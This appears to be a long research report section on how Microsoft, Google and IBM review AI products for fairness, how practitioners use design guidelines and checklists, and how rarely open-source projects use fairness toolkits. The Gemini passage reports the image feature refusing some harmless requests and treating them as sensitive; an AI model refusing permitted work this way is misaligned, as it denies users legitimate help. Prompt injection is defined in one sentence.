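The first checkpoint in the 2022 Standard is the Impact Assessment, which reviewers must approve before development starts. If the assessment shows that a system is a "Restricted Use", the team must follow special requirements for that use. If it is a "Sensitive Use", the Office of Responsible AI can add its own requirements.

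According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Sensitive Uses include systems that could cause significant physical or psychological injury, such as factory safety alerts, and systems that affect people's rights and opportunities. The school tutoring model would almost certainly qualify because it affects pupils' opportunities.

Generative AI products also go through a review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about the product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. The procedure relies on the team building a system to report it as sensitive, and a team that thinks of its tutoring model as a harmless study planner might never do so. Factual questions, such as whether the output affects who gets a school service, should reduce this weakness because the answers depend less on the team's opinion of its product. Microsoft has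 also added quality control on the answers, but it doesn't report how often the checkers find mistakes.

At Microsoft, employees called responsible AI champions help colleagues in product groups apply the Standard, and leaders in each division put policy changes into practice. The company's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. A board committee also follows the programme.

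This is a serious system, but following its rules doesn't guarantee a fair product. The 2022 fairness goals allow a team to set its own maximum gap between groups, miss it, document the reasons and still release the software. It's unclear whether the re-engineered Standard still allows this. Microsoft describes the new structure in some detail, but its description doesn't cover what happened to the old fairness thresholds.

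### Review at Google and IBM

Google has separate reviews for models and for the applications it builds with them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through centralised expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of product. In its 2025 report, Google said that executives with expertise in responsible AI look at test results, mitigations and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch.

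The requirements depend on the product. For instance, an application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to mark the output as AI-generated, and one for children may need parental controls. Google hasn't published fairness requirements as detailed as Microsoft's 2022 text. An outsider can therefore judge whether a Google product seems consistent with the commitment to "avoid unfair bias", but has no list of steps to check the team's work against.

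IBM relies on a central AI Ethics Board, which it describes as a cross-disciplinary body that reviews the company's policies, research, products and services, among other things. A committee of senior executives oversees the Board and helps decide how much risk the company will accept. In its review of the Board's first five years, IBM (2024) describes one of the main procedures, the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment, in which people from different parts of the company examine a proposed use of technology and add safeguards. More recently, IBM has called the Board the Responsible Technology Board.

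Most projects probably never reach the Board. Each business unit has "Focal Points", employees who are the first contact for ethical concerns and who sort projects by risk. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, which relays a report by the research firm Gartner, says that Focal Points handle low-risk projects faster and leave the rest for the Board to review. This is a sensible use of a small board's time, but it relies on Focal Points recognising fairness problems, and IBM's developers had often marked bias as "not applicable" on their FactSheets when it could have applied.

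IBM cites Gartner for the benefits of wider coverage, closer alignment across the company, faster handling of low-risk work and a better-prepared Board. All four are about how well the process runs. IBM doesn't seem to publish figures comparable to Microsoft's on projects reviewed, staff trained or products changed, so its account is hard to check.

### What the annual reports count

Nearly all the headline figures from Microsoft and Google measure activity:

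| Figure | Activity or fairness result? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity | How many systems the reviewers changed or refused |
| Microsoft: nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the same period | Activity | The same, and how many concerned fairness |
| Microsoft: 99% of employees completed conduct training that covers responsible AI | Activity | Whether engineers can carry out a fairness evaluation |
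| Microsoft: more than 100 red-team operations in 2025 | Activity | What the testers found about bias |
| Google: more than 350 content red-team exercises in 2025 | Activity | The same |
| Google: bias tests of its Gemma models "within acceptable thresholds" | Fairness result, without a number | The scores and the thresholds |

The Sensitive Use figure does show that teams are using the procedure more. Microsoft has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year. Almost 30% of that year's cases were systems custom-built for particular customers. About 21% of those (roughly 28 systems) were in healthcare and life sciences, where an unfair model could keep someone from getting treatment, and 10% (roughly 13) were in financial services, where it could keep someone from getting a loan.

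But the count of 450 doesn't distinguish systems the reviewers approved unchanged from those they sent back. There is also no total for how many sensitive systems teams should have reported, so the share that went unreported is unknown. The larger figure of 2,500 is a little ambiguous too, since Microsoft describes it variously as reviews, as releases it assessed, and as cases that teams submitted for guidance.

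The 99% training figure is less impressive than it sounds because it refers to "Trust Code", a general course on business conduct in which responsible AI is one prominent topic. Microsoft also has more specialised training, including over 45 sessions since January 2026 with more than 4,000 attendees, but the examples it highlights are mostly about security. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that introduced the report, mentions training thousands of engineers and product managers on threats to AI agents and on prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text an AI system reads. Google's 2025 report includes $120 million for AI education and training, but this is for the public around the world and doesn't measure how well Google has trained its staff.

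Google's Gemma result is closer to what an outsider would want because the tests directly concern representational harm. They included BBQ, a question set that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Google reports that the results met its internal policies but does not give the scores or the pass mark in the report, so the result is as hard to interpret as a pass under the thresholds Microsoft sets for itself.

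Google and Microsoft also cite certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Google's certification covers the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, and Microsoft's includes Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification is useful because an outside auditor has examined the company's procedures, but it doesn't measure how well the product works, and a well-managed speech recogniser can still work badly for Scottish speakers.

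### Products that changed, and the tests they went through

Microsoft's latest report does describe some changes to products. When the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 tested it for child safety, they found that it could add children to a scene when nobody had asked for them, such as in a picture of people on a trampoline. They made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. This is an effect in the sense used earlier, because testing led the team to change the product.

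The case study doesn't show an effect on fairness, however. The team singled out explicit violence, nudity and child safety as risks for MAI-Image-1 and its successor. Both models make pictures of people, which the 2022 Standard placed under its goal on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, yet Microsoft describes no test in the case study of whom the models draw as a surgeon or a cleaner. The team may well have run one. Microsoft has added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal collection, but it doesn't report how its image models did on them.

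Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, refuses requests to profile people by protected characteristics or to evaluate an individual employee's performance. This safeguard is more relevant to fairness and rules out some of the most worrying uses, but the agent could still write worse replies for some users, a risk the published case study doesn't cover.

Microsoft comes closest to reporting on quality of service in its work on languages. It has launched a public leaderboard that compares speech recognition systems in 39 African languages, and it reports "measurable gains" from adapting language models to Chichewa, Inuktitut and Māori. These projects could help many people whom AI products serve badly, but they don't show how large the gaps in quality are in Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant.

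The imbalance partly reflects urgent new risks from AI agents that can spend money or delete files, and it is reasonable for the companies to report on them. Even so, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an independent survey of the field, concludes that responsible-AI practice across the industry has progressed unevenly and isn't keeping pace with deployment.

### Speech recognition and facial analysis at Microsoft

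The errors in Microsoft's speech recognition are a good test of its review process because outsiders found them first. The company's first Standard had been in force for only a few months when a study of the errors appeared in March 2020, so it would be harsh to conclude that the Standard had failed.

After the study, Microsoft hired a sociolinguist, an expert in how speech varies between communities, and tried to collect more varied recordings. Microsoft says the 2022 Standard records the pattern it followed, so the company based the rules on its experience with the product, at least initially. Microsoft says it learned the value of bringing in experts early, but in the Standard it only recommends that teams consult them.

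Microsoft's account of the episode is good evidence that the company changed how it collects data. But it contains no error rates from before and after the work, so readers can't tell how much better the software became for Black users.

Microsoft's decision in June 2022 to withdraw facial-analysis features from its Azure Face service is stronger evidence that the rules can change a product. The service would stop inferring people's emotions, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Microsoft also limited facial recognition to approved customers and uses, after a transition period for existing customers.

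Microsoft said it was bringing the service into line with the Standard. On emotions, it pointed to the lack of scientific agreement about what an emotion is, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. The main rule it cited was "fit for purpose", which requires evidence that a system solves the problem it is meant to solve. A team without that evidence must close the gap, stop offering the use or discontinue the system. This is much firmer than anything in the fairness goals. The rule also dealt with a fairness problem that a test for equal error rates might have missed, because if a scowl doesn't reliably indicate anger in anybody, a model could be equally wrong about every group.

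It's less certain that the Standard caused the withdrawal. Microsoft acknowledges that experts inside and outside the company had raised these concerns, so it might have dropped the features anyway. The company also ruled out only "open-ended" developer access to emotion recognition, leaving room for narrower uses.

### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers turn the company's principles into design decisions. Platformer said the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022.

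Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI over six years. The cuts left the Standard and the office that oversees it in place, so they don't show that product teams stopped following the rules. But former members told Platformer that colleagues often couldn't see how the principles applied to their own products, and that explaining this had been the team's job. Without that help, product teams might still follow the procedure but fill in the forms less well.

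At the time, Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. The number of people with "responsible AI" among their duties wouldn't show whether they had enough time for that work or enough authority to delay a launch.

### Gemini's images of people

One of Google's best-known fairness failures happened after a team had tried to prevent bias. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google launched an image feature in its Gemini chatbot, users found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

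Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice-president responsible, published an explanation the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that users around the world wouldn't see only one ethnicity, but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Google brought back images of people in August 2024 with a newer model, at first only for paying customers.

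Google's AI Principles at the time told staff to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and the team had evidently acted on that concern, so this doesn't prove that it ignored the principles. A varied set of pictures suits a request for ten surgeons but not one for soldiers in a particular army, and a one-line principle doesn't help an engineer distinguish the two cases.

The failure is better evidence about Google's testing. A tester who tried a couple of dozen historical prompts would probably have noticed the problem. It is unclear from Google's explanation whether nobody did this before the launch, or somebody did and the launch went ahead. In a memo to staff that news organisations published, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable and promised improved launch processes and more thorough testing. This suggests he thought the existing review was at least partly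 to blame.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can confirm that a document exists or that a company has removed a feature. Since January 2026, for example, Microsoft has published 20 cards describing its applications and platform services, and anyone can check whether they include results by group. Outsiders can't normally see the completed Impact Assessments, the thresholds a team chose, the reviewers' objections or the products that were never released. Not seeing unreleased products may make outsiders' judgments unfair to the companies, since the public doesn't notice when a review stops a harmful product in development.

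Microsoft has collected better evidence than it has released. In a guide to the research behind the 2022 Standard, it mentions internal studies of how product teams understood the proposed requirements and fitted them into their work. Those studies bear directly on whether teams can follow the rules, but the guide doesn't include their results. Microsoft could also report how many systems fell under each fairness goal, how many missed their thresholds at the first test, and what the teams did next. It could publish all of this without revealing trade secrets or naming customers.

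Without such figures, the most reliable check is to test the finished product, as the speech researchers did in 2020. That works for a chatbot or dictation service that anyone can use, but not for a system that Microsoft builds for a single hospital or bank, where the patients or borrowers may not know that a model is involved.

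## Do designers and engineers consult the guidelines and checklists?

Some designers and product managers do consult Google's People + AI Guidebook, and many of them act on its advice. They seldom use it for fairness, though, and nobody seems to have measured what share of practitioners have opened it. There is less evidence on Microsoft's design guidelines. Most of the evidence on the AI fairness checklist from Microsoft Research comes from people imagining how they would use it.

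### What readers do with Google's Guidebook

Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams in 14 organisations. They recruited through personal contacts, referrals from those contacts, and advertisements on LinkedIn and Twitter. Participants needed experience with the Guidebook, so the interviews can show what readers do with it, but not what share of practitioners have read it. The researchers acknowledge that they may also have attracted people who are unusually keen on guidelines.

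Sixteen participants worked at Google. Two of the authors had helped develop the Guidebook, though they didn't conduct the interviews, and Google's legal department took part in reviewing and approving the paper. Some findings are still unflattering to the Guidebook, and those are probably the safest to rely on.

Many participants used the Guidebook for teaching. Six gave talks based on it, one of them to an audience of 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and three built internal courses around its chapters. Seven who had never worked with AI before used the Guidebook to teach themselves.

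Seven participants used the Guidebook to win arguments. One product manager said that a discussion about a feature can otherwise come down to personal taste, and that tying a recommendation to a guideline makes it stronger. All four user-experience researchers in the study cited the Guidebook much as an academic cites earlier work. When data scientists asked one of them how far some interview findings generalised, the researcher could point to the Guidebook as well as the academic literature. These participants did use the Guidebook, but this is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, since people can also quote a guideline to support a decision they had already made.

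Teams also rewrote the advice. Eleven of the 23 had written their own internal guidelines, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. A designer of medical-diagnosis software said that teams would always have to select what was relevant to their field, however good the Guidebook was. Google's advice can therefore reach people who have never heard of the Guidebook, and a count of its readers would miss them. But each team also decides whether to keep the advice about fairness.

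Participants' main complaint was that the Guidebook is more useful for improving an existing design than for deciding what to build. Some did use its worksheets early on. One designer had colleagues separately write down who the product was for and what it would do for them, and their answers differed. But most participants noticed serious problems only during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive. Six recalled projects that had failed or been cancelled, and thought they should have spent longer defining the problem. Participants also wanted examples from their own fields. The Guidebook's three invented products are a running app, a plant classifier and a learning app, which are of limited help to someone designing software for medical scans.

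### The fairness advice is in the chapter they use least

Google puts most of the Guidebook's fairness advice in the chapter on data, which participants referred to less than any other chapter. The few who used it were dealing with bias in machine translation, speech recognition and CV screening. Most of the others said they had no use for advice on data because they worked with models pretrained by others. Of the 20 participants who weren't in lead roles, only three had helped to collect the initial training data.

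A designer can reasonably skip the instructions for a job she doesn't do, but her product can still be unfair. If her firm buys a speech recogniser and builds a dictation app around it, she can't add Scottish speakers to the training data. She could, however, test the app with Scottish users, make mistakes easy to correct, or argue for a different supplier. She would be more likely to find advice on those choices in the chapters about errors and feedback, which designers do read.

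Participants did run into fairness problems, and seven said they had difficulty reducing possible bias. Yildirim and colleagues concluded that practitioners lack a vocabulary for these problems. Three participants, for instance, described biased or incorrect outputs as a problem of users' "trust". People used the chapter on explainability and trust most, and a designer who turned to it for help with bias could end up explaining a biased result without reducing the bias.

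Participants who had helped choose or collect training data seemed more aware of possible bias. Working with the data may have made them notice it, or people who worry about bias may be more likely to get involved with data. There were too few participants to tell which.

### Advice that no one can follow alone

There doesn't seem to be a comparable interview study of people who use Microsoft's eighteen Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction. Before publishing them in 2019, Microsoft's researchers had 49 design practitioners check them against 20 existing AI products. This was a good test of whether designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in a product, but it isn't evidence that designers look them up, because the researchers gave them the guidelines. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), which covers guidelines from three large companies,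 called many of them "clearly aspirational rather than practical" and asked for research on whether companies follow them.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, came closer to answering that. They collected 280 recommendations, mainly from Microsoft, Google and Apple, and merged similar ones to leave 249. They then sorted these by subject:

| Subject | Recommendations | Example |
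|---|---|---|
| What users need and expect | 89 | Study how people do the task now |
| The user interface | 65 | Make it easy to correct the AI's mistakes |
| The AI model | 61 | Avoid unwanted bias and unfair stereotypes |
| Training data | 34 | Collect data that represents the expected users |

The researchers found that the companies tell teams what to do, but not how designers and engineers should do it together. This matters for fairness because much of the advice on it concerns the model and its data. A designer may read that training data should represent the product's users, but she usually needs an engineer to change the data.

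They then interviewed 21 professionals in 14 organisations, including engineers and data scientists, whom the Guidebook study lacked. They recruited participants through university alumni and other industry contacts, and asked each to describe an AI product they had helped build. Participants didn't need to have read any guidelines, so the interviews are better evidence of whether teams do what the guidelines recommend than of who consults them.

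Often the teams did not work as the guidelines advise. In many large organisations, AI researchers developed a new capability first and looked for a use afterwards. One designer had to invite herself and her colleagues to the session in which experts labelled the training data. An engineer said his team collects data first from its own members, then from people on other projects, and looks for outside partners to reach the target users only if it needs more. This is cheap and quick, and it might be harmless for an early trial. But if the British dictation team started this way in a London office, its software could work well for months before a Scottish speaker tried it.

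Some teams worked around the division of labour by sharing what Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions", which are rough sketches, data or notes that expose details one profession normally hides from the other. For example, a data scientist on a food-recommendation product wrote out the model's equations for a designer and showed how the weights were set, so the designer could work out what to ask users. Another designer researched which groups of users the product should serve, and discussed with the engineers and the product manager why each group was important. This resembles the step in Microsoft's Standard in which teams identify groups at risk, but *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* doesn't attribute the designer's work to any company's guideline.

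Fairness guidelines need similar translation. According to *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), designers and product managers often put in extra effort to explain abstract fairness guidelines in terms of their own products. Technical staff did the same for metrics. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user-experience researchers on a glossary that explained equalized odds and demographic parity through realistic situations. These teams clearly used fairness guidance, but only after someone had added explanations that it lacked.

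### Where the fairness checklist came from

A checklist is more demanding than a guidebook because someone can see which items the team has skipped. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid a problem seen in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures, and pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, sometimes missing critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

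The researchers therefore involved the intended users, recruiting 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including 15 product or programme managers, 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and five designers. After 14 interviews about how people currently handled fairness, they held two rounds of 90-minute workshops. Participants used sticky notes to suggest changes to a draft and coloured dots to mark items that would be particularly easy or difficult. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

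Participants wanted the checklist to follow the order of their work, so it has six stages. The examples in the last column apply it to the dictation software:

| Stage | Something the checklist asks for | What the dictation team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Consider who will use the system or be affected by it, and how each group benefits | List Scottish and second-language speakers among the users |
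| Define | Describe the data needed and look for potential harms | Notice that few recordings come from Scotland |
| Prototype | Test with different groups of users, even if the system meets its fairness criteria | Watch second-language speakers dictate real emails |
| Build | Ask affected groups, specialists and colleagues for comments | Consult a sociolinguist |
| Launch | Set up a way to respond to complaints and outside audits | Decide who answers a user who says it can't understand her |
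| Evolve | Monitor the fairness criteria and revise a system that fails them | Repeat the group comparison after each update |

The checklist is stricter than Microsoft's 2022 Standard in some ways. It calls for outside views at every stage, whereas the Standard only recommends talking to members of the groups at risk. Under the checklist, a team that can't fix a potential harm at the prototype stage should document why and consider abandoning development. After launch, it should consider withdrawing the system. But the checklist has no enforcement of its own, so a team can decide not to use it.

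The checklist also sets no numerical thresholds and leaves teams to define their own criteria. Some participants had worried about numerical targets, and one said that with them "it becomes easy to game, without making things more fair." The researchers wanted to prompt discussion, and considered structural engineering a better model than aviation. Structural engineers use checklists partly to make sure the right people have met and talked about the risks, including risks nobody could have listed in advance. But two teams could complete the checklist after very different discussions, and an outsider couldn't tell which had been more thorough.

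Most participants liked the idea, saying a formal process would help prevent problems from being missed and make it easier to raise a concern without looking like a troublemaker. They expected the most difficulty in consulting diverse groups and monitoring fairness after launch. Their teams typically tracked adoption, revenue or speed, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it before release.

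These reactions to a draft came from people who had agreed to spend an hour or more discussing fairness checklists. They are useful evidence of what practitioners want and expect to struggle with, but they don't show that anyone would complete the checklist in the week before a launch.

### Adapting the checklist to a real team

Microsoft's project page, *AI Fairness Checklist*, describes work with practitioners to support adoption of the checklist, but there seems to be no public count of teams that use it. The best available evidence is a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, in which Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud, and to draw storyboards of how their teams would do this.

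All thirteen participants had worked on fairness, and the researchers recruited partly through message boards on the subject. Even so, only three had used this checklist before. One had used Deon, an ethics checklist from the company DrivenData, and two had used checklists unrelated to responsible AI. The sample is too small to estimate how widely the checklist is used. But because so few participants had used it, many of the findings describe what people would do rather than what they had done.

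The data-science manager who had used Deon gave the fullest account of a checklist in practice. The manager's team reviews it in a meeting at the start of a project, sometimes as part of a half-day kickoff, and adds items for its field, such as protecting patients' health information. This saves time later if someone asks why a model includes race or gender, because colleagues can remind them that the team has already agreed to keep those columns, which it needs to measure differences between groups.

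Other participants explained why a general checklist is hard to use as it stands. One liked a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" A team would have to turn the question into a task, assign it to someone and set a deadline. For the tutoring model, the task might be to ask teachers whether they can overrule the model's choice of pupils.

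Participants mostly assumed that product or project managers would adapt the checklist, because these managers already handled compliance, and that data scientists would advise on which items applied. But participants didn't know who should judge whether an item was complete, or who could stop a release if the answers were bad. A product manager who had used the checklist wanted a trained adviser to review and approve the team's answers. Another participant suggested adding fairness questions to the existing privacy review, because colleagues were tired of reviews. That would probably get more teams to answer the questions, but a privacy reviewer may not recognise a poor answer about fairness.

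Madaio and colleagues argue that adapting the checklist is useful in itself because it gets a team to discuss fairness and agree on terms. This is plausible, and the data-science manager's experience supports it. If they are right, the checklist is harder to study, because a team could discard half the items and still benefit from having discussed which to keep. Adapting the checklist also depends on people taking part in good faith, as the same manager pointed out.

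### Newer guidelines and generative models

The Guidebook interviews were published in April 2023 and almost certainly took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, many more teams have started building on large models that another company trained. There seem to be no studies specifically on whether these teams consult the guidelines from Microsoft, Google or IBM, but the earlier research gives some reason to expect problems.

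Madaio and colleagues warn that teams building on bought-in generative models may be unable to work through the fairness checklist in order. A school that builds a tutoring chatbot on such a model can't specify the training data, and may not know what was in it. Its developers would have to decide which items to skip, which to pass to the supplier and which to do themselves. Participants in the Guidebook study had already skipped the advice on data. If teams with generative models do the same, they could miss much of Google's fairness advice while having more kinds of output to check. The school's developers can still compare the chatbot's answers for different groups without access to the training data.

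Recent studies of other guidelines mostly ask whether practitioners find the advice clear and useful, and they usually do. *What Should I Do?* (2026) reports a survey about guidelines for using AI responsibly in software engineering, which invited 4,000 Microsoft developers and also included developers at the drug company Pfizer. A majority of participants found each guideline clear and relevant and wanted to adopt it. The survey closed in September 2026, but its guidelines cover developers' own use of AI, not fairness in the products they build, and wanting to adopt a guideline doesn't show that developers have adopted it.

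In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026), eleven practitioners likewise found a guideline on the European Union's AI law understandable and relevant. They disagreed more about whether it was feasible, and their answers depended more on how their teams worked than on the guideline's wording. This fits the older interviews fairly well, since clearer wording won't help a designer who has no say over the data.

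*RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) presents 22 guidelines in an interactive tool. The team, from Nokia and its research arm, Nokia Bell Labs, tested the tool with 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company. They found that people in different roles could use the guidelines, and that the tool encouraged them to reflect on ethical issues early in development. An interactive tool may well be easier to use than a long document, but here too the study team supplied it to the participants.

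### From awareness to effect

*Doing versus Saying* (Bughin, 2024) surveys how far large firms have put responsible-AI practices into operation, not how many practitioners have heard of these guidelines. In Network Readiness Index's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), Bughin summarises what appears to be the same survey, covering more than 1,500 companies in ten major countries. About 80% had started some form of trustworthy AI. On average they had adopted four of ten practices, and only 2% had adopted all ten.

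Bughin mentions Google's AI Principles as an example of a private framework, but reports no figures on whether other firms know them, use them or find them difficult to apply. A company could adopt all ten practices without reading any of Google's documents, or give every designer the Guidebook and adopt none, so we can't use the survey to estimate what share of practitioners are aware of these resources. Most of the Guidebook's readers had heard of it from colleagues or other professional contacts, which suggests that awareness may be high in some circles and very low in others.

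Readers of the Guidebook could describe particular chapters and share worksheets they had made from them, which is good evidence that some people consult it. The evidence is strongest for designers and product managers. Some participants said that colleagues in engineering and data science also used the Guidebook, but the researchers couldn't recruit any.

Readers also gave believable examples of using the guidance. The design manager who worked on CV screening said the team had used the chapters to provide explanations, feedback and plenty of user control. When a user-experience researcher wanted to add explanations to a recommender system, colleagues asked whether the first version really needed them. The design team tested mock-ups with users and won the argument. There are far fewer examples for fairness, and the glossary and the kickoff meeting show people applying fairness guidance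 in general more than any one company's guidelines.

The evidence that the guidance improves products is weakest. Participants in the Guidebook study often thought the Guidebook had improved their products, but six said its impact was hard to measure. Those who did measure it mostly looked at adoption, satisfaction, engagement or how quickly users completed a task. These are sensible measures of design quality, but, like overall accuracy, they can hide worse results for some users.

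A controlled experiment could compare similar teams with and without a guideline, then test their products on different groups of users. Such experiments are rare in this field. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 included a controlled experiment of any kind.

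## How widely are the fairness toolkits used, and is use growing?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI teams use a fairness toolkit, and the two most relevant studies give different impressions of how widely they are used. In a 2026 review of 161 earlier studies, Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners have been actively adopting the toolkits since 2023. But researchers who searched public code on GitHub in March 2025 found only 20 applied machine-learning projects that used one. Both findings could be right, because the review relies mostly on interviews with people at companies, and most company code is private.

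### Low familiarity in the early studies

In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh published one of the first studies of practitioners and fairness toolkits. According to *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari's slides on their paper, they held a focus group to identify well-known toolkits and compared six of them. They then interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and ran a survey. Deng and colleagues list the paper among the early studies in which many participants had never used such tools, or had never heard of them. Lee and Singh's interviewees had already worked on fairness, so engineers in general probably knew even less about the toolkits.

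The evidence for low familiarity is rather thin, though low familiarity wouldn't be surprising, since AIF360 and Fairlearn dated only from 2018. Deng and colleagues cite five papers for the early period, two of them by Lee and Singh. A third is the think-aloud study of Fairlearn and AIF360, which deliberately recruited newcomers to fairness toolkits. Of the other two, one is about machine learning outside the big technology companies and one is about AI-based telepsychiatry in India. All five could have found low familiarity even if engineers at Google and Microsoft had been using toolkits every day.

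Some evidence suggests that attitudes have changed since then. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Marie Oldfield in which a larger share of respondents saw fairness as an important concern in their modelling work than in a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues. Oldfield took this as a sign of "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness", but acknowledged that the two studies differed in design and sample.

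Another researcher, Emmanuelle Vaast, avoided the sampling problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought people around them had begun to treat AI ethics as more important. This is better evidence of a trend, but it concerns opinions about ethics in general, and engineers who care about fairness don't necessarily use a toolkit such as Fairlearn. No one seems to have asked the same people twice about toolkits.

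### From 1,096 repositories to 20 projects

*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, published in October 2025 by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues at the University of Salerno, gives the most detailed count of actual use. The researchers studied seven toolkits: AIF360, Fairlearn, Google's Model Remediation, and four from outside the three companies. They used each toolkit's documentation to label every function as one that measures unfairness or one that reduces it. They then searched GitHub and found 1,096 repositories (project folders) in which a Python file or notebook loads one of the toolkits.

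Two of the researchers sorted these by hand, looking at the descriptions, folders and comments in each:

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Applied machine-learning project | 31 |
| Toy project | 25 |
| General machine-learning tool | 84 |
| Fairness tool, or a copy of one | 130 |
| Code for reproducing a research paper | 275 |
| Teaching material and other academic code | 258 |
| Other | 95 |
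| Unclassified | 197 |

Research and teaching account for nearly half of the repositories, and applied projects for only 2.8%. The team then cut the 31 applied projects to 20. They removed six copies of one project, another project with largely duplicated code, and two that loaded a toolkit only in documentation or sample snippets. They also corrected a project they had counted twice. (These corrections add up to ten, so one of the eleven is unexplained.)

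The 2.8% is the share of toolkit-using repositories that were applied projects, not the share of machine-learning projects that use a fairness toolkit. Cannavale and colleagues couldn't calculate the second share because they didn't count the applied projects that use no toolkit. The 20 applied projects they found would be one in a thousand if GitHub hosted 20,000 comparable projects, and one in ten if it hosted 200. Their conclusion that open-source projects rarely adopt these toolkits is still very likely right, considering how much machine-learning code is on GitHub.

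The unclassified group is also large. It contains repositories whose description was missing or not in English, or whose purpose the researchers couldn't determine. If applied projects were as common in this group as in the rest of the sample, there would be about seven more. There could be even more if, say, companies in Brazil or Japan tend to write documentation in their own languages.

### How many of the 20 were coursework?

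Cannavale and colleagues meant to exclude educational code, but their sample seems to include some. Two of the 20 projects have the university course code IE7374 in their names, and one also includes "Fall2024-G9", which looks like a term and group number.

Seven more projects fit the same pattern. They all started between late September and 1 December 2024, and their last recorded changes were in that December. Seven of the nine projects stopped on 9 or 10 December, as one would expect if students had a deadline. The subjects also overlap, with two projects on stock prices and two on air quality. The dates don't prove that all nine were coursework, since a small start-up could also stop work before Christmas. The number of coursework projects is probably between two and nine, and perhaps a little higher, because a few of the other projects were also very short.

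If all nine were coursework, eleven projects remain. One is KServe, a platform for running machine-learning models, which has 4,099 stars on GitHub, so many people evidently know about it. None of the other ten has more than one star, and they may never have had users.

The coursework also affects what the study can show about growth. At first sight the number of projects rises steeply:

| Year the project started | All 20 | Without the nine possible course projects |
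|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| Early 2025 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding the nine, as many projects started in 2024 as in 2023. These numbers are tiny, and a project may add a toolkit long after it starts, so they aren't good evidence that use was flat either. They do suggest that university courses were teaching students to check for bias, and some of those students may now be doing it at work.

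### Ninety-nine calls to measure, seven to reduce

In the latest version of each project, the researchers counted the calls, meaning the places where the code runs one of a toolkit's functions:

| Toolkit | Calls that measure unfairness | Calls that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 34 | 6 |
| Aequitas | 11 | 0 |
| Themis-ML | 4 | 0 |
| Google's Model Remediation, FairML and Audit-AI | 0 | 0 |
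| Total | 99 | 7 |

All seven calls to mitigation algorithms were to ones that work during or after training. The search found no use of reweighing or Google's Model Remediation.

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that developers overwhelmingly use the toolkits to measure bias and seldom to correct it. They are probably right that measurement is more common, but counting calls exaggerates the difference. A data scientist who computes six metrics, applies one mitigation algorithm, and computes the six metrics again has used the toolkit as its developers intended. Her code nevertheless contains twelve calls that measure unfairness and one that reduces it, a ratio not far from 99 to 7.

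The number of projects is a better guide. Four of the 20 included a mitigation function at some point. Some of the other 16 may have measured a gap and found it small. Others may have dealt with a gap without calling a toolkit, such as by collecting more data from the group for which the model performed poorly.

The researchers also looked for developers' reasons in the messages attached to 128 commits (saved changes) that added, removed or altered toolkit calls. The most common themes were updating a model (35 commits) and adding files (32). Another 16 commits were about adding bias detection. Fewer than 5% of the messages used words such as "debias" or "reweight". The messages are weak evidence of what developers intended, because developers write them in a hurry and one of the examples reads only "Add files via upload".

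### How long the code stayed

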